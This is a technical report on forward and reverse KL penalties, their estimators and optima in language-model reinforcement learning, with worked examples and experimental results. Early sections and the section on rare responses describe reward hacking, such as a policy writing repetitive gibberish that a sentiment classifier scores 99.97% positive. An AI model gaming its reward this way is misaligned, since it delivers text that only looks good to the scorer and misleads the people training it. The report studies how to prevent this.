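# Forward and reverse KL penalties and their estimators in language-model reinforcement learning

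## What the KL penalty is and what has to be chosen

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers use the penalty in reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a person or program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training began.

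Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give the usual objective. For a prompt x it is

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

and training looks for the parameters θ that make it as large as possible. Here y is a response, R(y) is its reward, and E is the average over the responses that the model in training would write. π_θ is that model, π_ref is the reference, and β is a number that sets how much reward a unit of divergence costs.

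### A language model as a policy

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a response, software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

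The probability of a whole response is a product with one factor per token, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π_θ(y | x) = log π_θ(y₁ | x) + log π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) + … and so on to the last token.

The reward R can come from a learned model or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its score becomes R. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response. For a maths problem, it might extract the final answer and give 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise.

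### What happens without a penalty

Rewards only approximate what developers want, and a policy trained to maximize one will find outputs that score well but aren't what they want. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes a model trained to continue passages from books, with a sentiment classifier as the reward and no KL penalty. The model produced "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily" for three quite different passages. The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive on average. With an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices spread out, the text was still gibberish, because the bonus gives the policy no reason to stay near English.

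An earlier paper, *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), measured the drift in a small network that was trained to predict the next note on 30,000 songs, then trained further on rules of music theory. When the further training used the rules alone, the pretrained network gave the new model's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026 per note. Choosing randomly among the 38 possible actions would score about the same, so the model had kept almost nothing of what it had learned from the songs. The versions that kept a link to the pretrained network scored higher on this measure, and listeners still preferred their melodies to those of the pretrained network.

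Larger models fail in more varied ways. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repeated text, sudden changes of language, excessive special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches an extremely wrong answer. Shah and colleagues add catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the reward does not test.

### Two divergences between the same two models

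KL divergence takes two distributions in order, and the order matters. Each direction is an average of a log ratio, and the distribution written first supplies the samples:

- Reverse KL: KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = the average of log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses y from the policy.
- Forward KL: KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) = the average of log(π_ref(y) / π_θ(y)) over responses y from the reference.

Both are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The penalty in the objective above is the reverse one.

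The simplest case is a single choice between two tokens, A and B. The reference assigns them equal probability, while the policy now assigns more to A.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| π_θ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| log(π_θ / π_ref) | 0.588 | −1.609 |

Reverse KL weights the log ratios by the policy's probabilities: 0.9 × 0.588 + 0.1 × (−1.609) = 0.368 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Forward KL flips the signs and weights by the reference's probabilities: 0.5 × (−0.588) + 0.5 × 1.609 = 0.511 nats. Forward KL is larger here because it gives B, which the policy rarely chooses, a weight of 0.5. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own choices, so it gives B a weight of only 0.1.

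Papers disagree about which KL divergence is "reverse". This report follows Lambert and Shah et al. in using the word for KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use it for KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), because it reverses the order of the divergence they set out to minimise. Their warning that a popular implementation "incidentally minimizes reverse-KL divergence" is therefore about forward KL in this report's terms. A reader who mixes up the conventions will read a paper's results backwards, so it is safer to check which model comes first in the brackets than to rely on the name.

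The KL divergence between distributions over whole responses splits into per-token terms, much as the log-probability does. Tang and Munos write the reverse KL as an expectation over responses sampled from the policy, where each response contributes the sum of the KLs between the two models' next-token distributions at each step. If the policy faced the A-or-B choice three times with the same probabilities, the sequence-level KL would be 3 × 0.368 = 1.10 nats.

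That sum has too many terms to compute exactly for real text. Ziegler and colleagues used continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than 10¹¹² possible continuations. Training code therefore samples responses, computes the log ratio of each one's probabilities under the two models, and averages the log ratios. An estimate from a single sample can be far off. For example, the response A, A, B has a log ratio of 0.588 + 0.588 − 1.609, or about −0.43, even though the KL divergence is never negative.

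### The policy gradient

To improve the policy, the algorithm needs to know how the average reward changes when θ changes. The reward itself is no use for this, since a human judgement or an answer checker has no derivative with respect to θ. The policy gradient differentiates the probabilities instead:

1. The average reward is the sum over responses of π_θ(y) R(y). Only π_θ(y) depends on θ, so the gradient is the sum of R(y) ∇π_θ(y).
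2. By the chain rule, ∇π_θ(y) = π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y).
3. Substituting gives E[R(y) ∇log π_θ(y)], an average over the policy's own responses, which sampling can estimate.

Now suppose every response earns a reward of 1. The average reward is then 1 whatever θ is, so its gradient is zero, and step 3 becomes

E[∇log π_θ(y)] = 0.

Much of what follows relies on this zero-mean identity. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of a set of teaching notes on reinforcement learning, calls it the EGLP lemma and uses it to prove that rewards from before an action drop out of that action's gradient.

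We can check both results on the two-token policy, using a single parameter z, the log odds of A. At π_θ = (0.9, 0.1), increasing z raises log π_θ(A) at a rate of 0.1 and lowers log π_θ(B) at a rate of 0.9. The average of these rates of change under π_θ is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0, which matches the identity. If A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, the policy gradient is 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.09, so gradient ascent increases z.

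Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient. With 0.5 subtracted, A scores 0.5 and B scores −0.5, and the gradient is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) × (−0.9), which is again 0.09. The constant is called a baseline, and the reward minus the baseline is called an advantage. A good baseline reduces sampling noise. The number that multiplies ∇log π_θ for a sample is its gradient coefficient, which sets the direction and size of the push on that sample's probability. A term that gives every sample the same coefficient contributes nothing to the gradient on average and adds only noise.

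Two algorithms built on this gradient come up often. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which reuses each batch of samples for several updates and removes the incentive to move a sample's probability more than, say, 20% from its value when the batch was drawn. In language-model training, PPO normally uses a second network, about as large as the policy, that learns to predict rewards and so supplies the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on the company DeepSeek's mathematics models, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the second network. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

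### From the reward to the loss

The penalty began life inside the reward. Jaques and colleagues borrowed it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. At each step they added log π_ref − log π_θ for the chosen note to the scaled music-theory reward. Averaged over the policy's own notes, that is a reverse KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues carried the idea over to a large pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and trained with PPO on the modified reward

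R(y) − β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

They gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy in the region where the learned reward can be trusted, and in their style tasks it was the only term that encouraged coherent, on-topic text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, kept the same design. It penalised the KL divergence at every token from the model trained on human demonstrations, to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

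*DeepSeekMath* moved the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, the quantity that the software differentiates. Its algorithm, GRPO, computes advantages by comparing whole responses within a group, and the stated reason for the move was that a separate deduction at each token would have complicated that calculation. The move also changes the gradient. DeepSeek's run used a β of 0.04.

RLHF still relies on the penalty, but many RLVR recipes now leave it out, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, according to Lambert's 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. A verifier is harder to fool than a learned reward model, so there is less reward hacking for the penalty to prevent. Lambert's group tested a small penalty while training agents to work in a computer terminal. It made collapses milder but lowered the reward, and the group set β to zero.

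### A limit on each step is something else

Reinforcement learning also uses KL divergence to limit how far a single update may move the policy. This second use is easy to confuse with the first because both formulas contain a KL term and often a β. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO, 2015) limits the KL between the policy just before the update and the policy just after. PPO limits the change by clipping instead, though Schulman and colleagues also tested a KL penalty. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, clipping scored 0.82 and the best KL penalty scored 0.74, while using neither scored −0.39. In *KLip-PPO* (2026), Colletti and Holzinger prove that a KL term whose coefficient varies from sample to sample exactly reproduces the gradient of PPO's clipped objective.

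These methods differ from the penalty in the objective in which policy they measure from. The per-update limit measures from the latest policy, which changes with every update, so it limits the size of each update but not the total distance from the reference. For example, suppose the two-token policy starts at the reference and raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Under TRPO's measure, KL(old ‖ new), no step exceeds 0.045 nats, so a limit of 0.05 would allow all four. The policy still ends 0.511 nats from the reference by the same measure, and the limit would allow it to continue to 0.99 in further small steps. A penalty towards a fixed reference would have grown at every step.

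Direction matters much less for small steps. When the probability of one of two outcomes moves from 0.5 to 0.6, KL(old ‖ new) is 0.0204 nats and KL(new ‖ old) is 0.0201. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states the theoretical guarantee behind trust regions with KL(old ‖ new), which it calls the forward direction, then replaces it with the reverse direction and notes that the guarantee still holds.

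GRPO both clips against the policy that drew the samples and adds a β-weighted KL term towards the reference. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each long round of training, so the reference changes only between rounds.

### Four choices

Anyone who adds a penalty towards a reference to a training run has to settle four things.

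1. The direction. Reverse KL averages over the policy's responses, which the run has already sampled. Forward KL averages over the reference's.
2. The estimator, meaning the formula that turns the two models' probabilities for a sampled token into an estimate of the divergence. The usual candidates go by k1, k2 and k3.
3. The place. In the reward, the estimate is a fixed number that acts only through the policy gradient. In the loss, the software differentiates the formula itself. Tang and Munos showed that an estimator can be right on average and still give the wrong gradient when differentiated, so it makes little sense to pick the formula without knowing where it will go.
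4. The strength, β. Suppose again that A earns 1 and B earns nothing. The policy at (0.9, 0.1) collects an average reward of 0.9 and the reference collects 0.5. With β at 0.1 the reverse KL penalty barely registers, and the policy's objective is 0.863. At 1 it is 0.532, only just better than never having moved. At 2 it falls to 0.164, and the policy would do better to go back to the reference.

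## Choosing the direction: what each KL asks of the policy

The usual advice on choosing a KL direction comes from a problem with no reward, and most of it changes when a reward is added. According to this advice, reverse KL is "mode-seeking" and forward KL is "mass-covering", where a mode is a peak in a distribution. A reverse KL penalty would then make a policy settle on one kind of answer, while a forward KL penalty would keep it spread over many.

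### One curve fitted to two peaks

The original problem is to approximate a complicated distribution p with a simpler one, q. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, took a p with two peaks and found the closest single Gaussian under several divergences. Depending on the divergence, the best Gaussian covered one peak or stretched across both.

Suppose the peaks are equally large, sit at −3 and 3, and each have a standard deviation of 1. Minimising forward KL, KL(p ‖ q), gives the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as p. It is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3.16, so it covers both peaks, but its density is highest midway between them, where it is about 28 times that of p. Minimising reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p), gives a Gaussian that covers one peak and puts little probability on the other. Its reverse KL is about 0.69 nats (log 2), compared with about 0.84 for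 the best Gaussian centred between the peaks.

Both results follow from where the log ratio becomes infinite. Each KL is an average over samples from the distribution written first, so reverse KL is infinite if q puts any probability where p has none, and forward KL is infinite if q has none where p has some. In a penalty, p is the reference and q is the policy. A reverse KL penalty is therefore infinite if the policy can write a response that the reference never would, and a forward KL penalty is infinite if the policy can no longer write a response that the reference would.

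Language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the penalties can become large but not infinite, and they grow at very different rates. If the reference gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each and the policy moves towards always choosing A, reverse KL rises towards a limit of 0.69 nats. Forward KL reaches 2.8 nats when the policy gives B a probability of one in a thousand and 6.2 nats at one in a million, and it keeps growing without bound as that probability falls.

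Minka also gives a discrete example, which is closer to language. Two binary variables are always equal: both are 0 with probability 1/4 and both are 1 with probability 3/4. The approximation has to treat them as independent. The forward KL fit gets each variable's frequencies right but puts 3/8 of its probability on pairs that never occur. The reverse KL fit always produces the same valid pair. Minka concluded that neither is better in general, since the choice depends on which properties of p one wants to keep.

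In all of these cases q is too simple to match p. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) repeats the fit with a q that has a separate adjustable probability for every outcome, and minimising either KL then reproduces every peak. So the slogans describe how a model approximates a target it can't match. A language model is far more flexible than a Gaussian, but less flexible than a table with a separate adjustable probability for every possible response.

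### Where the reward and the penalty balance

With a KL penalty added to a reward, the policy should trade off higher reward against staying close to the reference, rather than match the reference. If the policy could be any distribution, we could solve for the point where the two balance.

For reverse KL the solution takes three steps:

1. Write the objective as one average over the policy's responses: E[R(y) − β log π_θ(y) + β log π_ref(y)].
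2. Take out a factor of −β, which leaves −β E[log π_θ(y) − log(π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))].
3. Divide π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) by its sum over all responses, Z, to make it a distribution, and call that π\*. The objective is now β log Z − β KL(π_θ ‖ π\*).

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL term is smallest when the policy equals π\*. The optimum is therefore

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

The third step also shows that maximising reward with a reverse KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to π\*, the reference policy reweighted by the reward.

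For forward KL, only one part of the penalty depends on the policy, and the derivation goes through a balance condition:

1. Maximise Σ π_θ(y) R(y) + β Σ π_ref(y) log π_θ(y), subject to the policy's probabilities summing to one.
2. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. The marginal gain must therefore be the same number, λ, for every response: R(y) + β π_ref(y)/π_θ(y) = λ.
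3. Solve for the policy: π\*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − R(y)).

If every response is possible under the reference, λ has to be larger than the highest reward. As λ rises, the sum of the probabilities falls steadily from infinity towards zero, so exactly one value makes them add up to one. Tang and Munos point out that a binary search will find it. They also found that a common way of coding the penalty leads to this optimum by accident. Before the formula was used in language models, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) derived it for tree search and showed that the share of visits the search gives to each action approximates the same solution.

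The forward KL penalty lacks the reverse penalty's matching property. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases such as a constant reward, the gradient of the objective with a forward KL penalty isn't the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. Intuitions about minimising forward KL therefore don't necessarily apply to a forward KL penalty.

### Three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the reference. A is wrong and earns a reward of 0, while B and C are right and earn 1.

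With β = 0.5, reverse KL multiplies the probability of each right answer by e² ≈ 7.39 before normalization. This gives weights of 0.6, 2.217 and 0.739, and dividing them by their sum gives the first result in the table. For forward KL, λ must satisfy 0.3/λ + 0.2/(λ − 1) = 1, which gives λ ≈ 1.262.

| | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reverse, β = 0.5 | 0.169 | 0.623 | 0.208 |
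| Forward, β = 0.5 | 0.238 | 0.572 | 0.191 |
| Reverse, β = 0.05 | 0.000000003 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Forward, β = 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.728 | 0.243 |

At β = 0.05, the wrong answer, A, has a probability of about 3 in a billion under reverse KL and 2.9% under forward KL. The difference arises because reverse KL has a ceiling. Dropping A altogether adds 0.92 nats of reverse KL, a penalty of 0.046 after multiplying by β, and raises reward by 0.6. Under forward KL, lowering A's probability from 2.9% to 3 in a billion would raise reward by another 0.029 but increase the penalty by another 0.48. As β shrinks, A's probability falls exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL but only in proportion to β under forward KL.

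Forward KL does cover more here, but the extra coverage goes to the wrong answer. B and C stay at 3 to 1 in every row because both formulas multiply equally rewarded answers by the same factor. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why by splitting each KL into parts for the overall share of correct answers, the mix among correct answers, and the mix among wrong ones. The reward depends only on the overall share, and the two mixes add no penalty when they match the reference, so they match it at the optimum.

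When the reward is simply right or wrong and the policy is flexible enough, the two directions therefore offer the same set of policies and differ only in the β that produces each one. In this example, forward KL at β = 0.325 gives the same policy as reverse KL at β = 0.5. Getting 90% of answers correct takes β = 0.38 with reverse KL or β = 0.18 with forward KL. So comparing the directions at the same β partly compares different penalty strengths.

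### Responses the reference would almost never write

The two directions differ much more when the reference gives a high-reward answer almost no probability. Suppose we add a fourth answer, D, a string of gibberish to which a learned reward model mistakenly assigns a reward of 2. The reference gives D a probability of 10⁻¹². With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives D a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ under reverse KL and 65% under forward KL, where the three sensible answers share the rest.

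Forward KL averages over the reference's responses, which almost never include D, so the penalty for making D common comes only from the probability that the other answers lose. Under reverse KL, the same policy would incur a penalty of about 17 nats. In the limiting case where the reference gives a response zero probability, GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the optimal policy under forward KL can still give it positive probability if its reward is higher than that of every response the reference can produce and β is small enough.

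None of this matters unless training samples D, and a policy that starts at the reference won't sample a one-in-a-trillion response. But the policy can drift there in small steps, as the model of Ziegler and colleagues drifted into repeating "easily". I think this is the strongest argument for reverse KL when text can fool the reward, and the slogans leave it out. It matters much less for an answer checker that is hard to fool.

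### Close to the reference the directions agree

None of these differences shows up while the policy is still near its reference. Write each of the policy's probabilities as π_ref(y)(1 + ε(y)), where ε is the relative change. The changes average to zero under the reference, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. Expanding the logarithms then gives

- reverse KL ≈ ½ E_ref[ε²] − ⅙ E_ref[ε³]
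- forward KL ≈ ½ E_ref[ε²] − ⅓ E_ref[ε³]

with E_ref for an average over the reference's responses. The leading terms are identical. For the two-token policy's move from 0.5 to 0.6, ε is 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, and the shared term alone gives 0.02 nats, which is why the two directions come out almost equal there. At 0.9 it gives only 0.32, well short of the true 0.368 and 0.511.

The same agreement holds for other pairs of divergences. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats forward and reverse KL as f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the ratio π_θ/π_ref over the reference. Reverse KL uses f(x) = x log x, and forward KL uses f(x) = −log x. Any two f-divergences whose functions have the same curvature at x = 1 agree to second order, and both of these functions have a curvature of 1. The paper also gives a single formula for the optimum under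 a family of f-divergences, and both optima above are special cases of it.

The optima also converge as β grows. Both approach π_ref(y)(1 + (R(y) − E_ref[R])/β), so the relative change in each answer's probability is proportional to the difference between its reward and the reference's average reward. In the three-answer example at β = 5, both directions give A a probability of 0.551. Direction therefore hardly matters under a strong penalty, but it starts to matter at the low values of β that people use when they want the reward to dominate.

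### What decides how many good answers survive

GX-Chen and colleagues go on to ask when the optimum gives all the high-reward responses a high probability. Under reverse KL the answer follows from one formula for any two responses:

log(π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β.

If the reference gives two responses equal probability and β is 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, a response that scores 0.1 higher ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, their probability ratio stays the same as in the reference, whatever β is. Lowering β therefore doesn't make a correct but unusual answer more likely relative to a correct and common one.

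When both differ, the two responses are equally likely at one value of β, and the more likely response changes as β crosses that value. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs and two reward peaks. The formula gives a switch at β = 0.132, and the simulated policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

Suppose C in the three-answer example earns 1.1 instead of 1. Under reverse KL, B and C are then equally likely when β is 0.1/log 3, or about 0.091. At β = 0.05, reverse KL gives B 29% and C 71%, while forward KL gives B 14% and C 83%, so the supposedly mass-covering penalty produces the more lopsided split. At β = 0.01 the order reverses, and B gets about 0.01% under reverse KL and 3% under forward KL. Neither policy is diverse at that point, and in this example the change in β matters more than the change of direction.

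The paper's main claim is that coverage depends mostly on β and on how large the reward differences are relative to the differences in reference probability. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so "low β" only means something relative to the reward scale. The version published in 2026, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, makes the broader claim that with a weak penalty or equal rewards, both KL directions tend to concentrate the optimum on a single high-reward region. I'd qualify this for equal rewards, where the optimum is only as concentrated as the reference already was among the right answers.

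### Changing the reward instead

If the objective's optimum isn't diverse, one fix is to change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues call their method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. It works on each batch of sampled responses:

1. Pick a threshold τ for what counts as a good response.
2. Among the good ones, find the response that the reference thinks most likely, and call it the anchor, z.
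3. Replace the reward of every good response y with R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)). Leave the other rewards alone.

The extra term makes y and z equally likely under the ratio formula. In the original three-answer example, B is the anchor, and C's reward rises from 1 to 1 + β log 3. At β = 0.05, C's reward is 1.055 and the reverse KL optimum becomes 50% B and 50% C.

The proof covers reverse KL only. GX-Chen and colleagues also show simulations in which MARA evens out the probabilities of the good responses under forward KL, but the correction isn't exact there. With the same altered rewards and β = 0.05, the forward optimum for the three answers is 24% B and 73% C, so the correction overshoots and makes the rare answer, C, about three times as likely as B.

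The tests on real models are encouraging but fairly small. In the cleanest one, Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, had to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2, and both answers earned the same reward. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the model already favoured before training. With MARA, many runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. The collapse under the ordinary penalty goes further than the theory predicts. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original mix of 1s and 2s, so unless the model almost always chose 1 before training, something in the training process must have caused the rest of the collapse. When every answer earns the same reward, only the penalty opposes such drift, and a weak penalty opposes it only slightly.

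On open-ended chat questions, the MARA models scored higher than GRPO on a reward model not used in training (1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL, against 1.32 for GRPO, with standard errors of about 0.1). The number of distinct answers also rose, from 3.96 under GRPO to 4.14 and 4.62, but a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning didn't improve. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, with about the same structural variety.

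### A different diagnosis for right-or-wrong rewards

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, also starts from the idea that a reverse KL penalty is distribution matching, and concludes that the problem is the KL's direction. The rewards are binary, with a checker marking each response right or wrong. Without a penalty, all policies that are always right score the same, whether they repeat a single correct answer or use them all. A small reverse KL penalty breaks the tie. As β goes to zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference with its wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up to sum to 1. For the three answers, this gives probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

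Both papers say that the ideal optimum keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers, and both regard very small values of β as the danger. They disagree about whether that optimum is good enough. GX-Chen and colleagues object to the preserved 3 to 1 ratio because rare correct answers stay rare. Dymetman wants to preserve that ratio but thinks real policies fail to reach the optimum.

Dymetman's argument for this is that no language model gives wrong answers a probability of exactly zero, so its reverse KL to the filtered model is always infinite. Training therefore can't use the filtered model directly as a reverse KL target and can only approach it by lowering β, which moves the optimum towards it. But a model that generates one token at a time often can't represent the filtered model, though it can easily represent a policy that recites one correct answer. When β is small, even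 a small gain in accuracy can outweigh a large loss of closeness to the reference, so training is pushed towards the recitation. Dymetman offers this as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

In a toy model, sequences have three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 valid. The base model produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time. In the policy, each token depends only on the one before it, so the last token can't depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on three sequences, 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

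This example and a similar result from Dymetman are good evidence that very small values of β make training go wrong, but weaker evidence that reverse KL is the reason. In this set-up, a policy that is always valid can write at most three sequences, because the first and last tokens are connected only through the middle one. Perfect accuracy therefore requires that much narrowing under any penalty. The reverse KL objective doesn't favor the further collapse from three sequences to one. A policy that spread itself over 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions would be just as accurate and closer to the base model, so it would score higher at every β, but gradient ascent failed to find it. In Dymetman's case, training failed even though the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, and starting from a solution at a milder β reduced the collapse substantially.

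*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward, not from either KL direction, and that a KL penalty can only oppose that pressure. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy assigns to that outcome.

Dymetman's remedy is to minimise the forward KL, KL(filtered model ‖ π_θ), with the filtered model as the target and no separate reward term. This differs from a forward KL penalty, which is used alongside a reward and measures divergence from the unfiltered reference, wrong answers included. To support moving away from reverse KL, Dymetman cites *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026), whose training runs favoured forward KL, but none of the toy model's runs uses a forward KL penalty.

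Some existing methods come close to what Dymetman proposes. They sample many responses and fine-tune on the ones that score well, which GX-Chen and colleagues interpret as an approximate forward KL fit to a high-reward target. In the toy model, the exact version of that fit stayed much closer to the filtered model than the collapsed policies did. But its outputs were valid only 39% of the time, barely better than the base model's, for the same reason that Minka's forward fit put 3/8 of its probability on impossible pairs.

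## What experiments on the direction found

A forward KL penalty averages over responses from the reference, but on-policy training samples responses only from the policy. To compare forward and reverse KL, researchers therefore have to obtain samples from the reference or approximate them, and the studies below did so in different ways.

### How to get a forward KL

The simplest method is to sample from the reference. Because π_ref doesn't depend on θ, the gradient is

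∇KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) = −E_ref[∇log π_θ(y)],

so reducing forward KL means raising the log-probability of responses that the reference wrote. That is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the reference's own output. The reference never changes, so a developer can generate the responses once, before training, and then remove the reference from memory. The cost is the generation, plus the risk that the policy overfits to a fixed pool of text.

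Another method reweights each of the policy's samples by δ = π_ref/π_θ, since E_ref[∇log π_θ] = E_θ[δ ∇log π_θ]. This needs no extra responses, but the reference must score each one, and the weights vary enormously over long responses. Suppose a response is twenty independent A-or-B choices, with the policy at (0.9, 0.1) and the reference at (0.5, 0.5). A typical response from the policy has 18 As and 2 Bs, and its weight is about 0.0006. A response with ten of each has a weight of about 27,000, but the policy produces one only about six times in a million. The expected weight is exactly 1, but the average in almost any real batch would be close to 0.

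Another option is a token-level approximation, which runs both models over a response from the policy and computes the exact forward KL between their next-token distributions at each position. This removes the noise, but it still includes only positions that the policy reached. If the policy has stopped opening with a certain method, the penalty applies to the lost opening but not to what the policy would write after it.

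Matching the filtered model, which is the reference with its wrong answers removed, is harder than matching the reference itself. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) rules out a forward KL to the filtered model because nobody can sample from it directly. Reweighting avoids the need for direct samples, but the weights are noisy.

### Pass@k

Most of these experiments report Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If n samples for a problem include c correct ones, the unbiased estimate is

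Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer in four samples, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Pass@1 is accuracy, and pass@k at large k measures how many problems the model can solve at all. The two can differ widely. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at every k, while a model that solves every problem 20% of the time scores 20% at k = 1 and 97% at k = 16.

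### Forward KL as rehearsal

Li et al. presented the most detailed comparison at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Their method, Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL), uses stored samples:

1. Before training, draw eight responses to each prompt from the starting model.
2. Put a prompt in the "near-perfect" set if at least six of the eight are correct (seven for Qwen models), and in the "exploration" set otherwise.
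3. Draw one more response to each near-perfect prompt, and keep the prompt there only if that response is correct.
4. Train on the exploration prompts with the reward and no penalty, and on the near-perfect prompts with the divergence and no reward.

Each update mixes 2,048 fresh responses with 256 stored ones. With forward KL, training on the stored responses amounts to rehearsing correct answers to problems the model could already solve.

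Li et al. also tested the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL to an equal mixture of the two models and cannot exceed log 2. The baselines were GRPO without a penalty, DAPO (a GRPO variant that also has no penalty and clips more loosely), and GRPO with the usual reverse KL penalty on every prompt at β = 0.01.

The main runs trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to turn questions into SQL database queries, using only the BIRD dataset. The trained models were tested on BIRD and on Spider, which covers other databases, and also on mathematics. "Greedy" accuracy is measured by taking the most likely token at each step. The maths column averages Pass@k over six test sets, with k between 8 and 64.

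| | BIRD greedy | BIRD Pass@16 | Spider greedy | Spider Pass@16 | Maths Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

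The two KL directions tie on BIRD, but forward KL does better outside the training data, leading by five points on Spider at Pass@16 and by more than twelve on maths. Every trained model still has a lower Pass@16 than the starting model on both SQL tests.

Li et al. measured forgetting more directly. They took the problems that the starting model solved within eight attempts and checked which ones the trained model still solved. Models trained with reverse KL or no penalty still solved about 85% of them. The reverse KL models kept a high share on BIRD but dropped to roughly GRPO's level on Spider.

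Training on maths gave smaller gaps between forward and reverse KL. For Llama, average Pass@k was 55.1 before training, 49.6 with reverse KL and 54.4 with forward KL. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it rose from 65.4 to 68.0 with reverse KL and 70.4 with forward KL, while single-answer accuracy was 40.6 with reverse KL and 41.4 with forward KL. On a 32-billion-parameter SQL model, forward KL reached 80.8 at Pass@16 on BIRD, compared with 78.8 for GRPO and 79.8 before training. Li et al. report no reverse KL run at that size.

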